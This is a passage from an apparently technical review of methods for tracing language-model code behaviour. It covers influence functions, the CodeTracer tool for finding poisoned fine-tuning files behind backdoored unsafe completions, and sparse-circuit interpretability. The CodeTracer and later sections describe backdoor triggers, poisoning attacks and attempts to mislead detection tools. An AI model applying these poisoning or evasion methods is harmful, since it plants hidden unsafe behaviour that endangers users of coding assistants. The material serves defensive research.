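A common test for larger changes is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation also used to test ContextCite. Here researchers calculate it by retraining on random subsets of the training data instead of removing parts of a context. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the training examples. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used 50 retrained models to test TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients. The correlation was only 0.17 for GPT-2, even though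 they had full access to the model. It was 0.32 for a small image classifier and 0.46 for a model that composes music.

The gap between 0.17 and 0.845 can't be attributed to the methods alone, because the experiments also removed different amounts of data and treated randomness differently. Together, the results suggest that a good estimate for one repeatable training run may be little help in predicting what other runs on different data would have produced.

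Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested removal directly in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method adjusts one copy of the model to make a generated passage more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for the training examples whose loss differs most between the two copies. It therefore doesn't need a separate gradient for every training example. In a small experiment on literary text, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked examples and trained a new model from scratch. The generated passages became less likely, and the drop was larger than when they removed the top results of TrackStar or BM25. The test covered only four passages, but it measured the actual effect of removing training examples, which influence estimates are supposed to predict.

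### Groups of examples

Defenders of influence functions can argue that a noisy score for one file may still be useful when averaged with thousands of others. Sindlinger and colleagues found some support for this. In most of their tests, sentences with the property had a higher average contrast than the rest of the scored sentences, even where the top ten were disappointing.

For *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 17,000 maths and coding problems with worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each problem raised the probability of 100 correct answers, then averaged the scores by subject and difficulty. Hard maths problems helped with both maths and code. Among coding problems, the easy ones helped most with code.

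They tested this by replacing easy maths problems in the training set with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, rose from 33.8% to 35.3%, while the opposite swap lowered it to 30.0%. A larger model with 14 billion weights improved by only 0.2 points, and the opposite swap lowered its score by 1.5 points. These results agree in direction with the averages, but the gains are small. A gain of 1.5 points is about six of the 400 problems that Kou and colleagues say LiveCodeBench contains.

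Kou and colleagues also found that their estimates favoured solutions that look for another approach after reaching the right answer. Removing these further searches from the training set lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 33.8% to 32.0%. Findings like these can help a developer choose training data, but they don't identify the file that led a model to write a particular line. The estimates also cover only fine-tuning, and the model had already learned to program in its earlier training.

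Group estimates can also guide training while it is under way. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on general instructions, using scores calculated from the model's current weights at each step to discard the half of each batch that looked least helpful for summarising conversations. The model predicted text from that task better than one trained on all the data. In this case, the scores were used to choose data for a known purpose.

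### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether changing the highest-ranked examples would change a model's behaviour as the formula predicts. They studied four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights, focusing mainly on abstention, where the model declines to answer a question nobody can answer reliably. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by estimated effect on abstention and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking.

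They then retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses while keeping their instructions. Every run began with the same model and used the examples in the same order. Random selections of the same size served as controls.

Deleting examples or changing their weight had unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and changing the strength of the intervention did not fix this. Rewriting the examples' responses worked much better. The models abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when the new responses gave an answer. The effects were larger than for randomly chosen examples.

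Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. The table shows results for one test, HarmBench, where a higher score means safer behaviour. The model trained on the unchanged data scored 0.841.

| Change | Examples ranked as most supportive of refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
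| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the highest-ranked examples didn't lower the score more than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight didn't raise it. We would expect both effects if those examples were especially important for refusal. Changes of a few hundredths may also be chance, since deleting random examples moved the score too. Rewriting the selected examples to show compliance had a far larger effect, but careful selection didn't help on another test of harmful requests, where the same rewriting gave 0.334 for the selected examples and 0.346 for random ones.

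Rewriting an example changes its gradient, so a successful rewrite doesn't confirm the formula's original prediction. It suggests that the rankings can identify examples whose rewriting would strongly affect the model, which is useful to a developer who wants to stop a model from turning off certificate checks. Deletion is the more relevant test for attribution, because attribution concerns what the model would have done without the original example.

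This also affects how to read the coding study, because Kou and colleagues replaced some problems with new ones, which resembles rewriting more than deletion. Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the data at a time, so their negative results for deletion show that working with groups of examples doesn't always make the estimates reliable.

### Many copies of the same lesson

Deletion may have had little effect because the model learned the same thing from the remaining examples. For example, suppose the averaging model is trained on 100 files that call `requests.get`, 90 of them with `verify=False`. It learns the proportion, so it gives the setting a probability of 0.9. The formula estimates that removing one of the 90 files would lower this by 0.001, which is almost exactly right.

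Each file looks unimportant by itself, as the repeated source files in a context did. Adding up all 90 scores still underestimates the files' combined effect. The total predicts that removing them would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.81, but a model trained on the other ten files would never write the setting. The formula assumes that each removal has the same effect, while the real effect grows as fewer copies remain.

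A large corpus probably contains far more than 90 copies of such a common setting. None of the experiments above measured how influence functions handle near-duplicates. Berdoz and colleagues saw something related in the literary texts, where the combined effect of their highest-ranked examples kept growing as they included more of them. Their explanation is that influence on style spreads over many passages.

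### Training order and later stages

The classic formula does not account for the order of the training examples. Suppose the averaging model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example in turn, which is closer to how real training works. If it is trained on 1, 1 and then 4, it ends at 2.375, and without the 4 it ends at 0.75. If the 4 comes first, the model ends at 1.25, so removing the 4 changes the result by only 0.5, less than a third of the 1.625 change when it comes last.

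Methods that follow the training run can take this into account. TracIn adds up the similarity between gradients at several saved versions of the model, and SOURCE and MAGIC estimate how an example's effect carries through later updates. These methods need more records from training, and Sindlinger and colleagues left out SOURCE and MAGIC because they don't scale well to many queries. The results also describe only what one model learned from a file in one training run. That is what someone investigating a particular line needs, but a model trained on the same files in another order might have learned something else.

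Coding models also go through several stages of training. An influence study of the last stage will always rank some example first, even if the model learned the behavior in an earlier stage. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts. Removing one attempt changes the weights, which can change every later attempt, so there is no fixed dataset to remove one example from. Liu and colleagues say their software can collect gradients during reinforcement learning, but their comparisons with retraining used ordinary training on text. Whether influence estimates are reliable for code learned through reinforcement learning is an open question.

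### What an investigator needs

Calculating influence requires the model's weights, its training examples and a way to compute gradients for both the examples and the output. Methods that follow the training run also need saved versions of the model or details of each update. A model's developer can have all of this, but outsiders usually don't.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether outsiders could estimate influence using a substitute model they trained themselves on the same data. This worked fairly well when the substitute had the same basic design as the original. For GPT-2, a substitute two-thirds of the size gave a correlation of 0.165, close to the 0.169 from one of the same size and design. A substitute with 3% as many weights gave 0.104. Substitutes with a different design did much worse. For the image classifier, even a larger network from the same broad family scored only 0.10,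 compared with 0.32 for one with a matching design. Training the substitute to imitate the original's answers made little difference.

They also calculated scores with a version of GPT-2 that hadn't yet been fine-tuned on the examples. These scores had a correlation of 0.18, slightly higher than the 0.16 from the fine-tuned model. This is convenient for choosing training data but less encouraging for attribution, because scores that don't depend on whether the model has seen the examples may reflect general similarities between texts more than what the model learned.

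All these substitutes still need the complete training data, which Zhang and colleagues assume the outsider has. The summaries the law requires contain no examples to score.

Software for people who have the data and the weights has improved quickly. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free library that stores gradients on disk and spreads the work over several computers. The library includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, and Sindlinger and colleagues used it for their evaluation. Repeating all their reported experiments would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor, including training the models. Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library and can handle models with 110 billion weights on four high-end graphics processors.

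Those speed tests scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 262,000 tokens. The training data of OLMo 2, which OLMoTrace can search in seconds, are about 18 million times as large. Developers can reduce the computation by storing compressed gradients and reusing them for later queries, or by scoring only the files that a corpus search has already found. Scoring only those files would miss the prose advice and reorganised code that influence functions are supposed to help find.

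## CodeTracer: finding the poisoned files behind an unsafe completion

Influence estimates work poorly when a model has learned the same habit from thousands of files. Tracing should be easier when an attacker has planted a few files to teach it a behavior it would not otherwise learn. These files, called poisoned examples, often create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor writes unsafe code when its context contains a particular cue, called a trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few specially made files in the training corpus could make the code-completion systems of the time suggest insecure code.

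*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a tool for finding poisoned files after a user reports unsafe code. The investigator works for the company that fine-tuned the model and has the user's prompt and the code the model wrote in response. The company still has its fine-tuning corpus, but it doesn't know how the attacker worked or how many files are poisoned. It also has no gradients from the training run, because saving one for every example would take too much space.

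### From one completion to a list of files

CodeTracer first has OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the reported prompt and code and write a structured summary, called a fingerprint. The fingerprint contains the type of flaw, a simplified version of the unsafe code, an explanation of the danger, other ways to write the same code, and the offending snippet itself. For the download function, it would presumably list disabled certificate checks as the flaw and include variants such as storing `False` in a variable and passing that variable to `verify`.

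The next stage searches the corpus for code that resembles the quoted snippet. CodeTracer splits each training file into functions and, like HST, uses a neural network (here UniXcoder) to turn the snippet and every function into lists of numbers. If $\hat{c}$ is the snippet, $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the functions in file $d$, and $f$ is the network, the file's score is

$$\mathcal{H}(\hat{c},d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\operatorname{sim}\big(f(\hat{c}),f(d_i)\big),$$

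where sim measures how similar two lists are. Because the score uses only the best-matching function, an attacker can't hide one unsafe function by surrounding it with fifty harmless ones. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

GPT-4.1 then compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and judges, yes or no, whether the file expresses the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer reports every file that gets a yes as poisoned.

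CodeTracer never uses the model that wrote the unsafe code, so it would return the same files even if that model had never trained on them. Its result is therefore a match between the files and the code, though found by a more sophisticated method than comparing wording.

### Twenty poisoned files among 80,000

Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. In the main tests, CodeTracer searched 80,000 clean files from this collection and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for an attack that needs several variants of each example. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-Multi, an open model from Salesforce, on these same files. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* instead says that the poisoned examples went into the full collection.

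The researchers tested three unsafe patterns. The first is `verify=False` in a call to `requests`, as in the download function. The second fills in web page templates in a way that can let an attacker run code on the server, and the third opens a network service to every network the computer is connected to. For each pattern, they tried eight published attacks, which differ mainly in how they disguise the unsafe code. The poisoned models wrote the attacker's code for 17% to 89% of the target prompts.

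CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any of the 24 combinations of pattern and attack. Ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%. The table shows some of the results for disabled certificate checks under the simplest attack. Before any files were removed, the model wrote the unsafe code for 89% of the target prompts.

| Method | Poisoned files missed | Clean files flagged | Attack success after removing flagged files |
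|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 83% | 66 | 78% |
| RAGOrigin | 86% | 85 | 88% |
| Poison Forensics | 71% | 109 | 73% |
| CodeTracer | 1% | 26 | 3% |

CodeTracer took about 47 seconds per trace and cost $0.33, compared with 102 seconds and $0.35 for ContextCite. In the template tests, the share of missed files stayed at 4% or less when GPT-4.1 was replaced with any of five other models, including the open Llama-3.1-70B, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one company's model.

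Most of the methods compared with CodeTracer were designed for other tasks, so they were weaker competition than their number suggests. RAGOrigin traces errors to documents that a model retrieves while answering. ContextCite here treated training files as if they were parts of a prompt, which doesn't test the effect of training on them. Poison Forensics is closer to CodeTracer's task because it groups training files by their estimated influence on the model. Gao and colleagues did not test gradient-based influence functions, which they rule out because the company has saved no gradients.

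The CodeTracer paper also doesn't report a plain text search for the trigger. In the main tests, the trigger was a comment included in the reported prompt, so searching the corpus for unusual lines from the prompt might have found many of the poisoned files immediately. Such a search would be less useful against triggers made of ordinary code, which CodeTracer also handled well.

### Removing the files and testing again

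Gao and colleagues removed the files that CodeTracer had flagged and then measured an attack success rate of 3% or less in every combination. They don't describe how they retrained the models, but deleting a file can change a model's behaviour only if the model is retrained without it.

Removing the files tests whether they contributed to the attack, which a list of matching files cannot do. If the files had merely resembled the unsafe code, removing them should have made little difference. The other tracing methods serve as a rough control. Poison Forensics flagged more clean files than CodeTracer in the table, yet the attack still worked 73% of the time after the files it flagged were removed, so training on less data does not by itself explain the drop to 3%.

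Removing the files one at a time would have been misleading, as with repeated patterns in a context, because the backdoor still partly worked when only a few poisoned copies remained. Poison Forensics found about six of the 20 poisoned files in the table's example, and removing them lowered the success rate by only 16 percentage points. In one of the template tests, it found all but three or four, and after their removal the model still wrote the attacker's code 20% of the time, down from 65%. Removing the files together therefore supports a claim about the group but doesn't show how much any one file contributed.

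Deleting the files that CodeTracer flagged removed some clean files along with the poisoned ones. Gao and colleagues don't report a test that deleted only the flagged clean files, which would have shown whether those files contributed anything. The poisoned files are still by far the likelier cause, since they were the ones that linked the unsafe code to the trigger.

Other studies include this comparison. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compares removing the most influential examples with removing random ones, and *Concept Influence* (2026) retrains models after removing the highest-ranked examples or the lowest-ranked ones. If a ranking is right, removing the highest-ranked examples should weaken the behaviour, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should leave a larger share of examples that cause the behaviour.

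### Clean files with the same flaw

CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files in each test. That is a false positive rate of less than 0.1%, which the paper rounds to 0.00. But most tests had only 20 poisoned files, so between 56% and 78% of the files it flagged in those tests were clean.

GPT-4.1 judges only 500 files, so the false positive rate could not have exceeded about 0.6% even if the model had flagged all of them. Help Net Security also points out that the three unsafe patterns are common in harmless code, so the rate is not very informative unless the clean files include code that looks like the poison.

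In this test, "clean" means only that the researchers had not planted the file. Some of the clean files that CodeTracer flagged may well contain a real `verify=False` that somebody wrote for an internal server. GPT-4.1 would then have been correct that the file expresses the same unsafe behaviour. That doesn't establish whether the file taught the model to respond to the trigger, which is what the investigator needs to know.

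One experiment was meant to check this distinction. Gao and colleagues put poisoned files from four attacks into the same corpus, with only one attack responsible for the reported code. They say that CodeTracer consistently identified the true source, but their numbers don't establish that. If each attack contributed the usual 20 files, the other three attacks account for 60 files that CodeTracer should not have flagged. Flagging all 60 would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate, which the paper's table would still show as 0.00.

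Gao and colleagues also tested CodeTracer on 8 million clean examples, whose source they don't explain, and it missed at most 2% of the poisoned files for the template pattern. In the smaller corpus, it had flagged 26 to 52 clean files for this pattern. If such files are equally common in the larger corpus, thousands of them would have been candidates for the 500 places. The poisoned files must have resembled the reported code more closely than nearly all of those, perhaps because the model had reproduced their wording. The result is encouraging for finding planted files but shows little about false accusations, because even 500 wrongly flagged files out of 8 million would round to 0.00.

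### Attempts to mislead the tool

An attacker who knows how CodeTracer works could try to hide poisoned files from it. Gao and colleagues tested two such attempts on the template pattern. One added irrelevant code to the unsafe functions to disrupt the search, and the other added comments meant to mislead the language model that judges the candidates. CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files in the first case and 2% in the second. The researchers designed both attempts themselves, so a more determined attacker might hide more of them.

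CodeTracer is vulnerable to false reports. Someone could invent an unsafe completion to get another person's files removed from the corpus, and CodeTracer would look for matching files as usual. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review each report. The company could also run the reported prompt on its model several times to see whether the unsafe code ever appears.

### Computing the gradients afterwards

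A company that keeps the model and the corpus can calculate gradients later, even if it saved none during training. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They saved computing resources by using a small model, calculating gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compressing the results. Not having saved gradients is therefore a weaker reason to rule out influence methods than Gao and colleagues suggest, at least for a corpus of this size.

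It is less certain whether those methods would find the poison. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on 5,000 instructions and responses, 5% of which were poisoned, so random guessing would fill 5% of the top places with poisoned examples. When influence functions ranked the examples, between 0.7% and 5.3% of the top ten were poisoned, depending on the model. Their own method, which compares the model's internal activity instead of gradients for its weights, put only poisoned examples in the top ten. However, every poisoned example began with the same trigger, which may have made the internal activity easy to match.

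Influence functions did much better in separate tests with false facts, such as wrong answers about the chemical symbol for silver. Between 60% and 98% of their ten highest-ranked examples were false. These tests used ordinary text and a far larger share of poisoned examples than CodeTracer's tests, so nobody has yet shown how gradient-based methods compare with CodeTracer on the same poisoned code.

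Gradients could have an important advantage because they can connect examples that look nothing alike. Reddy and colleagues studied two models with emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers to non-programming questions with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code. When one piece of each kind was picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. CodeTracer could not make this connection because it looks for files that contain the reported behaviour.

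### Behaviour that nobody planted

The researchers planted the poisoned files themselves, so they knew which files CodeTracer should find. Most bad code does not come from deliberately poisoned files. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe completions can have other causes, such as an unbalanced training set, and limit their method to backdoors.

When nobody has planted the behaviour, removing the suspected examples tends to reduce it without eliminating it. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the open model OLMo 2, which refused harmful requests but complied with about 7% of them when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Its training data included 378,341 pairs of responses, each marked to show which response was better, and some pairs wrongly favoured a harmful answer. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 pairs most closely associated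 with this fault and retrained the model. The rate of harmful responses fell by about 63%, to 2.9%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the marks lowered it to 1.7%.

Reddy and colleagues removed even more data for a smaller effect. They deleted about 188,000 examples, the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses, and trained three small models on the rest. An automated attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests succeeded 37% of the time against the resulting Qwen model, compared with 47.7% against the version trained on all the data. Removing a random 20% helped less, so the selection mattered. Most of the weakness remained, whereas deleting a few dozen files nearly eliminated the backdoors in CodeTracer's tests.

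An ordinary `verify=False` is probably more like these cases than like a backdoor. If a company used CodeTracer to trace the download function through its fine-tuning corpus, the tool might well return dozens of files with the setting, all written in good faith. Retraining without them could leave the model just as likely to turn off certificate checks, because it had already learned to do so in pretraining, the first and much larger stage of training, or because it was copying the two source files in its context.

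CodeTracer doesn't search the pretraining corpus, which Gao and colleagues assume is clean. That assumption may not hold. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents in pretraining were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor in that test made the model malfunction and didn't involve insecure code. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so a search would have to find it among far more clean text than CodeTracer has searched.

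*ToxScreen* (2026) addresses cases where the poisoned data may be unavailable to search, either because the attacker deleted it or because the users of an open model never had the training data. It tests ways to provoke the hidden behaviour using only the model. These methods can reveal a backdoor but can't identify the files that created it.

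## The string-closing circuit: explaining one coding decision by a model's parts

Retraining a model without certain files can show that those files caused a habit, but not how the trained model gets from its context to a particular token. Researchers try to explain this by finding a circuit, a small set of connected components in the model that together carry out one identifiable computation.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced one coding decision to a circuit of this kind. This group, at OpenAI, is separate from the Gao and colleagues who built CodeTracer. The decision is which quotation mark should close a string, or piece of text, in Python. A string can open with a single or double quotation mark but has to close with the same one.

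### Why ordinary models are hard to read

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in its context, and each place in the list is called a channel. Each layer in turn reads these channels and adds new values to them. Each neuron reads and writes the channels of a single token. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's channels into probabilities for the next token.

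In an ordinary (dense) model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. A suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Tracing one output backwards therefore soon leads to most of the network.

### Training with most weights at zero

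Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this tangle from forming. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code written by other OpenAI models, including 10 billion of deliberately simple and repetitive code. After every update, the training program kept only the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

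The model has too few connections to spread each concept over many neurons. The researchers left one part dense, a table that adjusts the probability of each next token using only the token before it, so the sparse part doesn't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

### Pruning the model to a circuit

They then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. The string task uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the opening quotation mark.

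To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model, removing as much of it as possible while it could still do the task. They divided the model into nodes, such as a single neuron or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel. A nonzero weight that connects two nodes is an edge. Each node $i$ gets a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes, and its normal value $x_i$ becomes

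$$\tilde{x}_i=m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average value over the training text. This replacement is called mean ablation. A node that is switched off still supplies a number, but the number no longer depends on the prompt. A program searches for the switches that minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

The first term is the loss on the task, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node kept. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

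The researchers ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find good settings. They also rescaled the pruned model's final scores, and they say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

### How the circuit chooses a quotation mark

Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The model treats `("` as one token, and it has to choose between `")` and `')`.

Two neurons in the first layer process the opening token. One has a positive value for either kind of quotation mark, so it shows where the string starts. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind it is. Both values are stored at the opening token, several tokens before the model predicts the closing mark.

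An attention head in layer 10 brings the information forward. An attention head compares a number from the current token, called the query, with a number from each earlier token, called the key. If $q$ is the query and $k_j$ the key of token $j$, the head gives that token the weight

$$a_j=\frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}$$

and adds up a third set of numbers, the values $v_j$, in proportion to these weights. In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that finds quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that tells them apart. The query is roughly the same for every token.

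As an invented example, suppose $q k_j$ is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or about 0.95. If the mark's value is $+1$ when it is double and $-1$ when it is single, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head's output is $+0.95$ or $-0.95$. A positive output raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

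The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four central parts (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are not used for this task. On ordinary Python code, one node at the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this node as a good example, and not all nodes are as easy to interpret.

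### Switching off the circuit, and everything else

The pruned model, in which every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average, still closed strings almost perfectly. When the researchers instead fixed the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance on the tasks collapsed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore describes the connections as both sufficient and necessary for the task.

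Gao and colleagues also checked the claim that the query is constant. Replacing the query with a fixed number raised the loss on ordinary code about 18% as much as setting it to zero did, so the simplified description is good but not exact.

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand in this way, spending roughly a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple, so the string-closing circuit is closer to a best case than a typical one.

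### Tracking the type of a variable

Another circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set (a collection without duplicates) or a string. The code creates it with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. When the name appears again, the model has to follow it with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The researchers believe the model uses two attention heads to track the type of the variable `current`. When the variable is created, a head in layer 4 copies its name into the channels of the token that follows, `set()` or `""`. That token then carries both the name and the type. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the earlier token carrying the same name and copies its type forward.

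This explanation is less complete. The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the published diagram is only a rough sketch. The researchers write that they "believe" the model works this way, whereas they are "confident" of the mechanism for closing strings.

### Sparsity, ability and cost

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Setting more weights to zero shrank the circuits further but made the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. Longer training improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

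Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros prevent. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but the researchers doubt they will ever match dense ones.

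### Can a readable circuit be wrong?

A pruned circuit might give the right answers by a method that the full model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) presents evidence that this happens. Drori trained small, two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. He then compared the pruned circuits with the models they came from.

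In one test, he pruned a model for a nonsense task. Given a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," the model had to output "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time, so pruning can create a behaviour by removing parts of a model. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed a smaller circuit of about 10 nodes.

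He also found components that worked differently after pruning. In one full model, an attention head focused on the person's name. In the pruned version, the same head gave every token equal weight. This still produced the right answer because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except on names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.

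The most direct test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. But every sentence Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name also worked. He pruned the same model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. He then tested those circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender, where the two rules give different answers. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they used the opposite-gender rule.

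A reply to Drori's post suggests how this can happen. Suppose one node raises the score of "she" after female names and another lowers it by the same amount. In the full model they cancel out, and the choice depends on other nodes. If pruning keeps the first node and removes the second, the first can produce the right answer alone. The commenter recommends letting an opponent program choose which of the discarded nodes to switch back on. A circuit that works only because certain nodes were removed should then fail.

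The layers' automatic rescaling can hide the same problem. Pruning shrinks the numbers in the model and the rescaling enlarges them again, so a few nodes that originally had little effect can end up determining the answer. When Drori kept the original scale, the circuits became much larger, and their answers for names of the same gender improved in one model but got worse in another.

### How far the objection reaches

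Drori didn't test the string-closing circuit, and his method differed in a way that may matter. He set removed nodes to zero instead of to averages because that gave him smaller circuits. He later acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful, but with them he would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. One commenter, however, had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros.

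Switching off the circuit does not fully answer the objection either, because the model could fail without a node even if the explanation is wrong about why it needs that node. Better support for the string-closing account comes from checks on the full model, which show, for example, that the output node tracks quotation marks through ordinary code.

The best answer to Drori's test with names comes from a third circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted, which determines whether the model closes one or two levels of a nested list. The circuit marks opening brackets, averages the marks over the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If that is right, the model should make mistakes when a long list lowers the average or an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raises it. Both kinds of input misled the sparse model, and the long lists also misled dense models of similar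 ability. This short description of the circuit correctly predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the researchers considered redundant.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, setting a supposedly irrelevant node to any value it has on ordinary text must not affect the result, whereas mean ablation only tests setting it to its average. In early experiments, the stricter standard was much harder to meet.

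### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used no pruning. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the best function checked only for the words `import` and `from`.

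They tested each description by restoring the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. If $r$ is the share of the damage repaired in the first case and $v$ the share in the second, the score is

$$s=\min(r,\,1-v).$$

A description passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of the tokens. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions also passed on new text. The last column counts only the weights whose descriptions did so reliably across ten samples.

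| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models are clearly easier to describe this way, but most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Some of these failures come from the method, because a short function of nearby tokens can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

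One weight in the string-closing circuit discourages the model from closing a string too early. Descriptions based only on the current token scored no higher than −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Descriptions that could also use the previous eight tokens scored as high as 0.83.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured effects in the full model, so their results can't be an artifact of pruning. They found when a weight matters, but did not determine what it computes or test whether the published circuit is correct. Their two quote neurons are numbered differently from OpenAI's, and each responds to one kind of quotation mark, so the two accounts may not describe the same parts of the model.

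### Connecting sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with bridges between them at every layer. A bridge translates the internal numbers of one model into those of the other. Training rewarded accurate translations and good next-token predictions when one model took over from the other partway through.

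The researchers then gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for quote type to what it would be if the string had opened with a single quote, and they used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar change worked less well in a test of whether a line should end in a colon, which is needed after `while True` but not after `return True`.

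Using the bridge, the researchers found a change in the dense model that affects which quotation mark it chooses. This didn't show that the dense model chooses the mark with the same 12 nodes, since the sparse model had learned to imitate the dense one and could have done so with a different mechanism. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and don't train a sparse one. They approximate a table of weights $W$ as the product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros:

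$$W\approx AB.$$

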